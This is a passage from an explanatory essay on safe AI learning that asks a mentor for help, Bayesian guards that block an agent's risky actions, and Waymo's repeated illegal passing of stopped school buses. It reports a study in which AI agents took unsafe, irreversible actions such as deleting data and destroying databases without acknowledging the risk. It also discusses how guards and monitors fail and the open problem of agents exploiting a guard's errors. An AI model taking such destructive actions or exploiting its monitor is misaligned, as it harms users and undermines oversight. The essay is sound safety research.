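Without further assumptions, no learner can achieve both aims. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the learner asks a question approaches zero, the worst-case chance of catastrophe approaches 100% as runs get longer. This is true even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

In the proof, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the learner has two actions. The range consists of many equal sections. In each section, one action has no risk, while the other has a small risk that is highest in the middle of the section. The safe action varies arbitrarily from section to section, so the learner can't use an answer about one section to infer which action is safe in another.

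For a run of a million rounds with 10,000 questions, the proof uses 100,000 sections. The learner can ask about at most a tenth of them, so it has to guess in at least 90% of rounds. About half of those guesses are wrong, which gives about 450,000 errors. If the risk changes by at most 1 per unit of input, the errors have an average risk of only 0.0000025 each, but together they make the chance of catastrophe about 68%. If the run is 100 times as long and the learner asks ten times as many questions, the chance rises to about 98%.

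The number of sections has to suit the number of questions, because the learner could ask about every section if there were too few, and if there were one per round, each error would add so little regret that the total would stop growing.

### Learning the mentor's rule

That proof works only if the mentor's advice follows no pattern. If the mentor is instead a doctor who operates on every X-ray spot above a certain size, a single unknown cut-off determines the right action for every spot. Each of the doctor's answers then rules out many possible cut-offs.

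The VC dimension measures how flexible a set of candidate rules is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every combination of actions. For rules with a single cut-off, it is 1, because no cut-off makes the doctor operate on the smaller of two spots but not the larger. In the construction above, it equals the number of sections, so it has no upper limit.

Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve both aims if the mentor's rule comes from a known set with a finite VC dimension and the inputs are not too concentrated on particular values. If an adversary can choose each input exactly, their proof requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition. Ordinary online learning, without catastrophes, relies on the same conditions. Plaut and colleagues also show that a learner can achieve both aims against such an adversary for some sets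 with a finite VC dimension but an infinite Littlestone dimension. They leave open whether this is true of all such sets.

Their algorithm combines two parts:

1. It keeps a weight for each candidate rule and picks a rule at random, favouring those with high weights. In a small random share of rounds it also asks the mentor, and it lowers the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.

2. Before following the chosen rule, it looks for the most similar earlier input for which the mentor recommended the same action. If even that input is too different from the present one, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.

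The second part works only if knowledge carries over between similar situations, which Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the mentor would ignore a 3 mm spot, ignoring a similar spot of 3.1 mm is probably almost as safe. For two inputs x and x′, the assumption is

difference in payoff at x between the mentor's action for x and the mentor's action for x′ ≤ L · (distance from x to x′)

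Risk may jump at 3 mm, and then size alone is a poor measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues reply that a better description would place these two spots far apart, and that the learner only has to measure how far an input is from earlier ones, without knowing L or the description itself. They also prove that without local generalization, avoiding catastrophe can be impossible even when the VC dimension is finite.

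The proof of the positive result multiplies the number of wrong actions by the most that each can cost. The random questions keep the number low, and the similarity check keeps the cost low. If a single feature such as size describes each input, the bounds scale as follows, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Rounds | Wrong actions | Extra risk of each | Total extra risk | Rounds with a question |
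|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 3% |

The number of wrong actions still grows, as in standard theory. But the algorithm requires closer matches for longer planned runs, so the loss from each wrong action shrinks faster than their number grows.

A learner with more features has to ask about more kinds of situation before everything looks familiar. By the same formula, a learner with ten features asks in about 72% of a million rounds, and would need 10⁴² rounds to bring that share down to 10%.

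### Earning reward when there is no way back

An agent that avoids catastrophe may still achieve very little. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore consider reward as well in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. They illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent with no other information can't tell which action is which.

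Some earlier theories judge an agent only by how well it acts in the states it has reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell is successful, since no action available there would do any better. The 2025 paper instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state and chooses their own actions. If the mentor reaches Heaven, an agent in Hell loses reward relative to the mentor at every step.

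The main theorem covers environments with infinitely many states, irreversible actions and no resets. Under assumptions like those above, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of steps on which it asks for help approaches zero. With one feature, and again ignoring constants and logarithms, the bounds on the average loss and the share of steps with a request for help are both about 3% after a million steps.

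The proof divides the lost reward into two parts: the loss from being in worse states than the mentor would have reached, and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states the agent is in. Let r be the bound on total extra risk from the catastrophe problem. Because the algorithm never observes payoffs, this bound holds for every definition of catastrophe at once, including "ending up in states that the mentor would have avoided". The loss from worse states is therefore at most r per step, or T·r over T steps, and the loss from worse actions is at most r in total. Together they are at most (T + 1)·r, and since r shrinks as the planned run gets longer, the average loss per step approaches zero.

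### When the mentor is wrong, late or never asked

Both guarantees are relative to the mentor. If the mentor is careless, a learner that causes catastrophes as often as the mentor does has zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell respond that high-stakes systems should have a mentor who is almost always safe. They suggest that if no such mentor exists for an application, perhaps nobody should use AI for it.

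In both papers, the mentor also answers before the agent has to act. A backup driver who needs two seconds to take over a car at 100 km/h gains control about 56 metres further on. When help is delayed like this, an agent also needs a known safe action to take while it waits. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a mentor may not be available at all, and suggests that an agent might learn caution from bad experiences that are not catastrophic, as people do after food poisoning.

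Help that comes after a mistake can be enough if a person can repair the damage. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) train simulated robots to detect states they can't leave without help, such as when an arm has pushed an object off a table. The robots learn to avoid these states and to call for help if they enter one. They need fewer interventions than robots trained with existing methods. Someone can put the object back, whereas a catastrophe, as Plaut and colleagues define it, can't be undone.

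The agent must also recognise when to ask. The theory assumes the agent measures similarity perfectly, which the 2025 paper compares to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The paper describes its algorithm as "not ready for practical usage", partly for this reason and partly because it requires too much computation.

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), AI agents took 97% of their unsafe actions without acknowledging any risk. Three quarters of the unsafe actions were irreversible, and the most common were overwriting files, deleting data and destroying databases. If the agents had asked for help only when they mentioned a risk, they would have asked about just 3% of their unsafe actions.

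### A guard that uses the most cautious plausible theory

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guard that doesn't depend on the agent noticing anything. The paper compares it to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, one of which is correct, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' predictions of harm, the majority can outvote the member who is right. If it uses the highest prediction, it can't underestimate the true risk, but one implausible theory can block everything. The guard therefore uses the highest prediction among theories that are plausible enough.

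It starts with a prior probability for each theory and updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule as data arrive. It then ranks the theories from most to least probable and keeps the theory in place n if

P(theory n) ≥ α · (P(theory 1) + … + P(theory n))

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Before each action, it calculates the bound

probability of harm under the true theory ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory it has kept

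and blocks the action if the right-hand side exceeds a threshold C. For example, four theories might make these predictions about an action:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 8% | 20% |
| 4 | 2% | 90% |

The weighted average of the predictions is 3.6%. With α = 5%, the guard keeps the first three theories, so its bound is 20%. With α = 1% it also keeps the fourth, and the bound rises to 90%. With α = 50% it keeps only the first, and the bound is 0.1%. If C is 10%, a guard that used the average would permit the action, while the guard with α = 5% would block it.

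Bengio and colleagues prove that the bound holds for every action at every step, with probability at least 1 − δ for the whole run, if

α < δ · (prior probability of the true theory)

The list of theories must include the true one, and it can be infinite as long as its entries can be numbered. The data need not be independent, so they can come from an agent that changes its behaviour as it learns.

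The proof uses Ville's inequality, as the betting arguments in the previous section did. One divided by the current probability of the true theory is like the gambler's money in that it can't grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. If it never does, the true theory's probability always stays above δ times its prior value, which is high enough for the guard to keep the theory on the list. The highest risk predicted by any theory on the list is then at least as high as the true risk.

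With the threshold C, this is an anytime safety constraint on the probability of harm from each action the guard permits. That probability averages only over the remaining uncertainty about an action's outcome under the true theory, not over steps or situations. The risks of permitted actions can still add up. If C is 0.1 and the agent takes 25 actions that each have a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 93%.

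### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guard on a bandit problem with ten arms. Each arm has a random subset of ten possible features, and the agent can see which ones. Some features are worth one point of reward and the others nothing, but the agent doesn't know which, so there are 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible theories. An arm's reward varies around the total value of its features with a standard deviation of 1.

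If a reward exceeds a limit E, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The researchers set E to about the best arm's average reward in a typical episode, so that seeking reward conflicts with safety. Pulling an arm whose average reward equals E causes an explosion half the time. To keep the risk to 10%, the average has to be about 1.3 below E. An episode lasts up to 25 steps and ends early if the guard blocks all ten arms. The researchers averaged the results over 10,000 episodes.

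With α close to 0, the guard blocked almost every action, even at the higher thresholds, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely blocked anything and the bandit often exploded. Taking more risk increased reward up to a point, but at C = 0.1 early explosions began to reduce it. For values of α in between, the guard performed much like one that averages over all theories. A comparison guard that used the true theory had almost no explosions when C was small, but many at C = 0.1, because the risks it permitted added up.

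Each theory starts with a probability of 1/1,024, so a guarantee with δ = 5% needs α below about 0.00005. The guard blocks almost everything when α is that small. For α above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing in this experiment.

In a separate test without blocking, the bound held more often than the theorem guarantees when α was large. These successes came from less dangerous arms, where an error matters less. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the guard usually underestimated the risk at the same values of α.

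### The cost in blocked safe actions

Some theories that fit the data will classify harmless actions as harmful, and Bengio and colleagues have not shown a limit on how much this will hamper the agent. They suggest letting a mentor demonstrate safe behaviour. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) takes this approach with a Bayesian agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when pursuing reward looks risky. The agent's regret relative to the best mentor grows more slowly than time, and its own policy doesn't cause any given event with a simple description before a mentor has. The paper leaves computable approximations of the agent to future work.

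Any guard that can't distinguish safe actions from harmful ones has to block some of the safe ones. *G-CARB* (2026) calculates the minimum share it must block for AI agents that use software tools. Suppose that in 20% of episodes an agent tries to send a message containing private data, and the guard can't tell these messages from harmless ones. To keep the probability of a leak to 5% per episode, the guard can let through at most a quarter of the messages, so it must block at least 75% of the harmless ones. Better information about where the data came from would let it block fewer harmless messages.

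*CORA* (2026) is a guard for agents that operate a phone. It gives each proposed action a risk score and executes the action only if the score is at or below a calibrated threshold. CORA resembles the Bayesian guard, but it limits the expected rate of harmful actions, so safe steps can offset dangerous ones.

### Missing theories and impossible calculations

If the true theory is missing from the list, the bound can fail badly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a guard that considers only two theories, in both of which the coin is biased. Suppose tails means harm, and its probability is 90% under the first theory and 10% under the second. If the coin has landed heads two more times than tails, the second theory is 81 times as likely as the first. With α = 5%, the guard drops the first theory and estimates the risk at 10%, when it is really 50%. More data don't fix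 this, because the probabilities keep swinging between the two theories forever.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell avoided Bayesian methods because these need a prior that includes the truth and an environment simple enough for the calculation. They still think it would be premature to give up on them. Their method replaces the Bayesian list of theories about the world with a measure of similarity and a known set of possible mentor rules, but both of these can also be wrong.

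Bengio and colleagues hope to derive bounds from partial theories, so that no single theory has to explain everything. These partial theories are similar to the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong.

The calculation may also be too large to carry out. Ten features, each with two possible values, give 1,024 theories, but 100 features give about 10³⁰. The proposed remedy is to train a neural network to estimate the probabilities and search for cautious theories. Finding the set of plausible theories is much harder than estimating the probabilities alone, and a network can make errors that the theorem doesn't cover. Bengio and colleagues leave open the question of how to stop an agent from learning to exploit such errors.

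A later design gives up the guarantee about the true risk. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm by more than a set amount. The paper argues that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that systematically hides danger. Its safety claim is based on what the available data imply and doesn't cover harm from mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. LawZero, a research organisation where Bengio works, wants to use such a predictor to monitor other AI systems and block their harmful actions.

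*What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) calculates that the rare misses of such a guard also add up over a run. The paper proves that recordings of unguarded agents are not enough, in general, to determine how well a guard would work. Blocking an action can change what the agent does next, so developers also have to test the guard while it is in control.

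## Waymo and stopped school buses: low crash rates and a repeated violation

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports far fewer injury crashes than human drivers have in the same cities. But its cars have repeatedly broken US traffic law by driving past school buses that had stopped for children. The risk here is the probability that a car illegally passes a stopped school bus when it encounters one. This risk barely affects an average over all of Waymo's driving because such encounters are rare.

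### From the first investigation to the recall query

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta approached a school bus from a side street. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued down the road past its other side. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, learned of this from the media and opened an investigation on 17 October. The agency listed only this incident in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), but thought it very likely that there had been others, since Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

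Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release that most of its cars received in mid-September. The cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. When a car was waiting for a school bus, its software could now determine that the car was blocking the bus and should move on. The company's fix prioritises staying stopped over getting out of the way, much like a hard constraint in a planner.

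Waymo installed the fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. Waymo knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

On 20 November, lawyers for the school district in Austin, Texas, wrote to Waymo that its robotaxis had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five of these incidents happened after Waymo said in a letter of 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Waymo was still installing the update until 17 November, so some of the five cars may not have had it yet.

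The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed that the update had already made its cars better than human drivers in this situation.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. The car then asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but can't impose rules, describes the incident in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The violation can't be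 blamed on a missing update. The car asked for help, as the theory recommends, but its mentor gave the wrong answer. Five other vehicles also passed the bus during the same stop, and nobody was hurt.

By that month, the Austin district had counted about two dozen incidents, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Education Week (2026) reported nine in Atlanta since May 2025, but Reuters later put the number at six. Talk1370, an Austin radio station, reported another incident on 25 March, in which children were boarding.

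On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its first investigation and opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents the agency identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March.

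### Counts without a denominator

The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. The faulty release had been in wide use for only about nine weeks before 17 November, while the period after that date covers almost a year. If there had been 20 incidents in the first nine weeks and 30 in the next 30 school weeks, 60% would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half.

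Waymo's reply suggests a larger improvement. The 12 citations in its recall report fell within about seven weeks. At that rate, the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November 2026 would have brought more than 30. If there really were none, the weekly rate has probably fallen by at least 90%. But a citation requires a record of the incident. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses have cameras that catch passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depend on people who happen to be watching. Koopman also counts two failed fixes before the NTSB began its investigation and asks how anyone can trust the next announcement that the problem is solved.

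Comparing Waymo with human drivers is harder still. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record at school buses was "perhaps 10x worse" than that of human drivers, while Waymo maintains that its record was better. Both claims depend on how often Waymo's cars encountered a stopped school bus.

Vehicles illegally pass the Austin school district's buses a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News, or about 194 times in each of 36 school weeks. Waymo's average in autumn 2025 was 1.5 a week, which is 0.8% of the total. Whether Waymos were worse than other drivers depends on their share of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. If that share was also 0.8%, they were about as bad as everyone else. If it was 0.08%, Koopman's estimate would be right. NHTSA requested the missing number in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which asked Waymo how many stopped school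 buses each of its cars had met.

### The crash record

Waymo's crash figures cover 220.6 million miles without a human driver, through March 2026. Waymo compares its crashes per mile with benchmarks for human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates, and it counts every crash involving one of its cars, whoever was at fault. It reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had, as quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026).

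EVwire reports the same results as crashes avoided: 45 with serious injuries or worse, 306 in which an airbag deployed and 707 with any injury. Dividing each figure by its corresponding percentage gives the approximate number of crashes on which that comparison is based. The intervals below are calculated from those numbers and assume that crashes are independent and the human benchmark is exact.

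| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 3 | 48 | 94% | 82% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed | 67 | 373 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Any injury | 155 | 862 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The figure for the worst crashes is therefore based on about three events. Even the least favorable end of its interval would be a large improvement, and chance alone can't explain any of the three results.

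The benchmark is a more serious source of doubt. Companies must report minor contacts involving self-driving cars to the regulator, while human drivers often report nothing. For their own analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) therefore had to decide which crashes a human driver would have reported to the police. They judged that only 22% of 736 crashes on public roads qualified. Of these, 64 involved Waymo's driverless cars, which had driven about 50 million miles, a rate of 1.3 per million miles. The researchers concluded that these cars do crash less often than people, which supports Waymo's result, but their analysis also shows how much such rates depend on which crashes are counted.

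Insurance claims avoid part of this difficulty because someone has to ask for money. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall. Against recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo carried out the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so it isn't independent.

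An average over several years also mixes different versions of the software. Waymo had driven about 100 million miles by July 2025, before the release that caused the school bus violations. Almost half of the miles in the crash record therefore provide no evidence about that release. Koopman makes the same objection, that safety over earlier miles did not predict how the new software would handle a school bus.

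None of the illegal passes appears in the crash record, because none ended in a collision. Breaking the results down by type of crash doesn't reveal them either, since a danger that has not yet injured anyone doesn't fall into any of the categories. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that researchers at Waymo divided the crashes from 56.7 million miles into eleven groups and found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

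### How both records can be true

Suppose a car encounters a stopped school bus on one trip in 10,000 and illegally passes 20% of these buses. In a million trips, it encounters 100 buses and illegally passes 20 of them, so violations occur on only 0.002% of trips.

Suppose also that human drivers would have 30 injury crashes in those million trips and the robotaxi has six. If one illegal pass in 1,000 injures a child, the 20 passes add 0.02 expected injuries. If the robotaxi illegally passed every stopped school bus, the passes would add only 0.1. In both cases, it would still have about 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

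If human drivers pass 2% of stopped buses, a robotaxi that passes 20% is ten times as dangerous to children at a bus stop, although it is five times as safe for road users as a whole. In an overall average, the car's good record elsewhere offsets its failures at stopped buses, just as low risk for one patient could offset high risk for another.

A limit for every kind of situation prevents this. It requires

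P(failure in situation s) ≤ τ for every kind of situation s

where the probability is an average over all the occasions on which the car meets that situation. With a threshold of 1%, the car above is far over the limit at school buses, while an overall limit of 1% of trips would leave it a margin of 500 times. For the same threshold, then, the limit for each situation is stricter than the overall one.

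It is weaker than a limit at every moment because it still averages within the situation. Suppose that after an update, the car drives past a stopped school bus whenever low sun hides the bus's lights from the camera, but never otherwise. If this happens at one bus in 200, the car fails at 0.5% of buses. This is within the 1% threshold, but each approach with the lights hidden would violate an anytime safety constraint.

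A regulator could treat "school bus in low sun" as a separate situation, but each new situation needs its own evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails at less than 1% of stopped buses, a company needs about 300 encounters without a failure. If a car encounters a stopped bus once every 10,000 trips, that takes about three million trips. Showing the same for each of ten equally common kinds of encounter takes about 30 million. Tests on a closed track or in simulation can supply encounters much faster, if they include the conditions that make the car fail.

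### Positive risk balance and unreasonable risk

Rules for automated driving express these limits mostly in words. "Positive risk balance" is a limit on the overall average. An ethics commission appointed by the German government applied it in 2017, concluding that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise to cause less harm than human drivers. Cars can meet this threshold even if they do badly in some situations, as long as they do well enough in others. The commission also put the protection of individuals ahead of calculations of total benefit, so it did not intend this to be the only test.

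"Absence of unreasonable risk" comes from safety engineering. ISO 26262, the international standard for safety in vehicle electronics, defines a risk as unreasonable if it is unacceptable in a particular context according to society's moral ideas. The definition sets no numerical limit, but because it refers to context, a car can have a positive risk balance overall and still pose an unreasonable risk in one kind of situation. US law also directs NHTSA to protect the public from unreasonable risk, and the agency pursued the school bus defect without first asking whether Waymo's cars were safer overall.

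Some rules combine the two ideas. Under the European Union's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles, a risk is unreasonable if the overall level of risk is higher than with a human driver in comparable services and situations. The word "overall" suggests an average, but "comparable services and situations" can support a separate comparison for school buses. The strictness of the rule depends on how finely an authority divides the situations.

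In its 2019 framework for automated vehicles, the United Nations forum that writes vehicle regulations instead said that these vehicles should not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable accident that results in injury or death. One such accident breaks the rule, however safely the vehicle drives in other situations. But the rule covers only accidents, so 20 illegal passes without a collision would not break it unless an authority treated them as evidence of a future accident. The UN adopted its regulation on automated driving on 24 June 2026.

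### What a strict limit can cost

The main argument for judging automated cars by their total record is that they prevent injuries. Waymo estimates that its cars, which now drive more than four million miles a week, prevent one crash with serious or fatal injuries about every eight days. By that estimate, if a regulator took them all off the road for a year over the school bus violations and human drivers made the same trips, there would be about 46 more such crashes. A reader of Koopman's article asked whether automated cars aren't worth accepting if they are much safer overall but less safe in a few rare cases.

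The same reasoning applies to the Austin district's request, which was for much less than a ban. Suppose Austin accounts for a tenth of Waymo's driving and a third of that takes place in the hours the district named. Stopping service in those hours for 180 school days would then lead to about 0.75 more serious crashes and, at the rate of autumn 2025, prevent 54 illegal passes. The two effects would balance if one in 72 illegal passes ended in a serious injury.

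If passes by human drivers were that dangerous, the 7,000 in Austin each year would seriously injure almost 100 people, and the actual number is far lower. A Waymo that passes a stopped school bus may be less dangerous than a distracted human driver who does so, because its sensors still monitor for pedestrians, as Waymo stressed in its recall report. On total harm alone, the company had a reasonable case for keeping its cars on the road. That case is weaker if many passengers would otherwise have taken a city bus or stayed at home rather than ridden with a human driver.

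### What an average leaves uncorrected

The distribution of harm matters as well as the total. Safer driving benefits everyone who uses the roads, but the added danger falls on children getting on and off school buses. These children also benefit from safer traffic during the rest of the day, but that doesn't justify a higher risk at the bus stop when the company knows about the problem and can act on it.

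An overall limit also gives a company little reason to fix a fault that adds few crashes. In the invented example, a perfect fix would lower the expected number of injury crashes from 6.02 to 6 per million trips. That difference is too small to detect in crash statistics, so a company that had to meet only the overall limit could leave the fault in place indefinitely. Waymo did correct its software, but under pressure from citations, a school district and two federal agencies, all specifically over stopped school buses.

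Koopman argues that a human driver with dozens of such offences would probably have lost their licence, and proposes a points system that would force a company to stop operating in the situations its cars keep getting wrong. Comparing raw counts is harsh on the fleet, which drives over 200 million miles a year and so will collect more offences than any person could. But all its cars run the same software, so an error in one is likely to recur in the others. Repeated offences are therefore stronger evidence of how the fleet will behave at the next school bus than they would be if 19 unrelated people had committed them.

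The conflict between saving lives overall and protecting children at bus stops is also limited, because a safety limit for one kind of situation rarely requires taking a car off the road. Koopman notes that Waymo could instead have put safety drivers in its cars during school hours or used bus-tracking software to avoid the stops. There is also a known safe action at a stopped school bus, which is to wait until the stop arm folds back in. Waiting causes a short delay and may annoy the drivers behind.

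A strict limit does far more harm where a car has no such action. A car merging onto a busy motorway can't remove the risk by waiting, because stopping on the slip road is dangerous too. If it merges slightly worse than human drivers but does everything else much better, banning it until it has mastered merging could cause more deaths than it prevents. In that case, the car's overall safety is a better reason to let it drive while its developers work on the problem. The people exposed to the extra risk are at least part of the same traffic that benefits from the car's better driving elsewhere.
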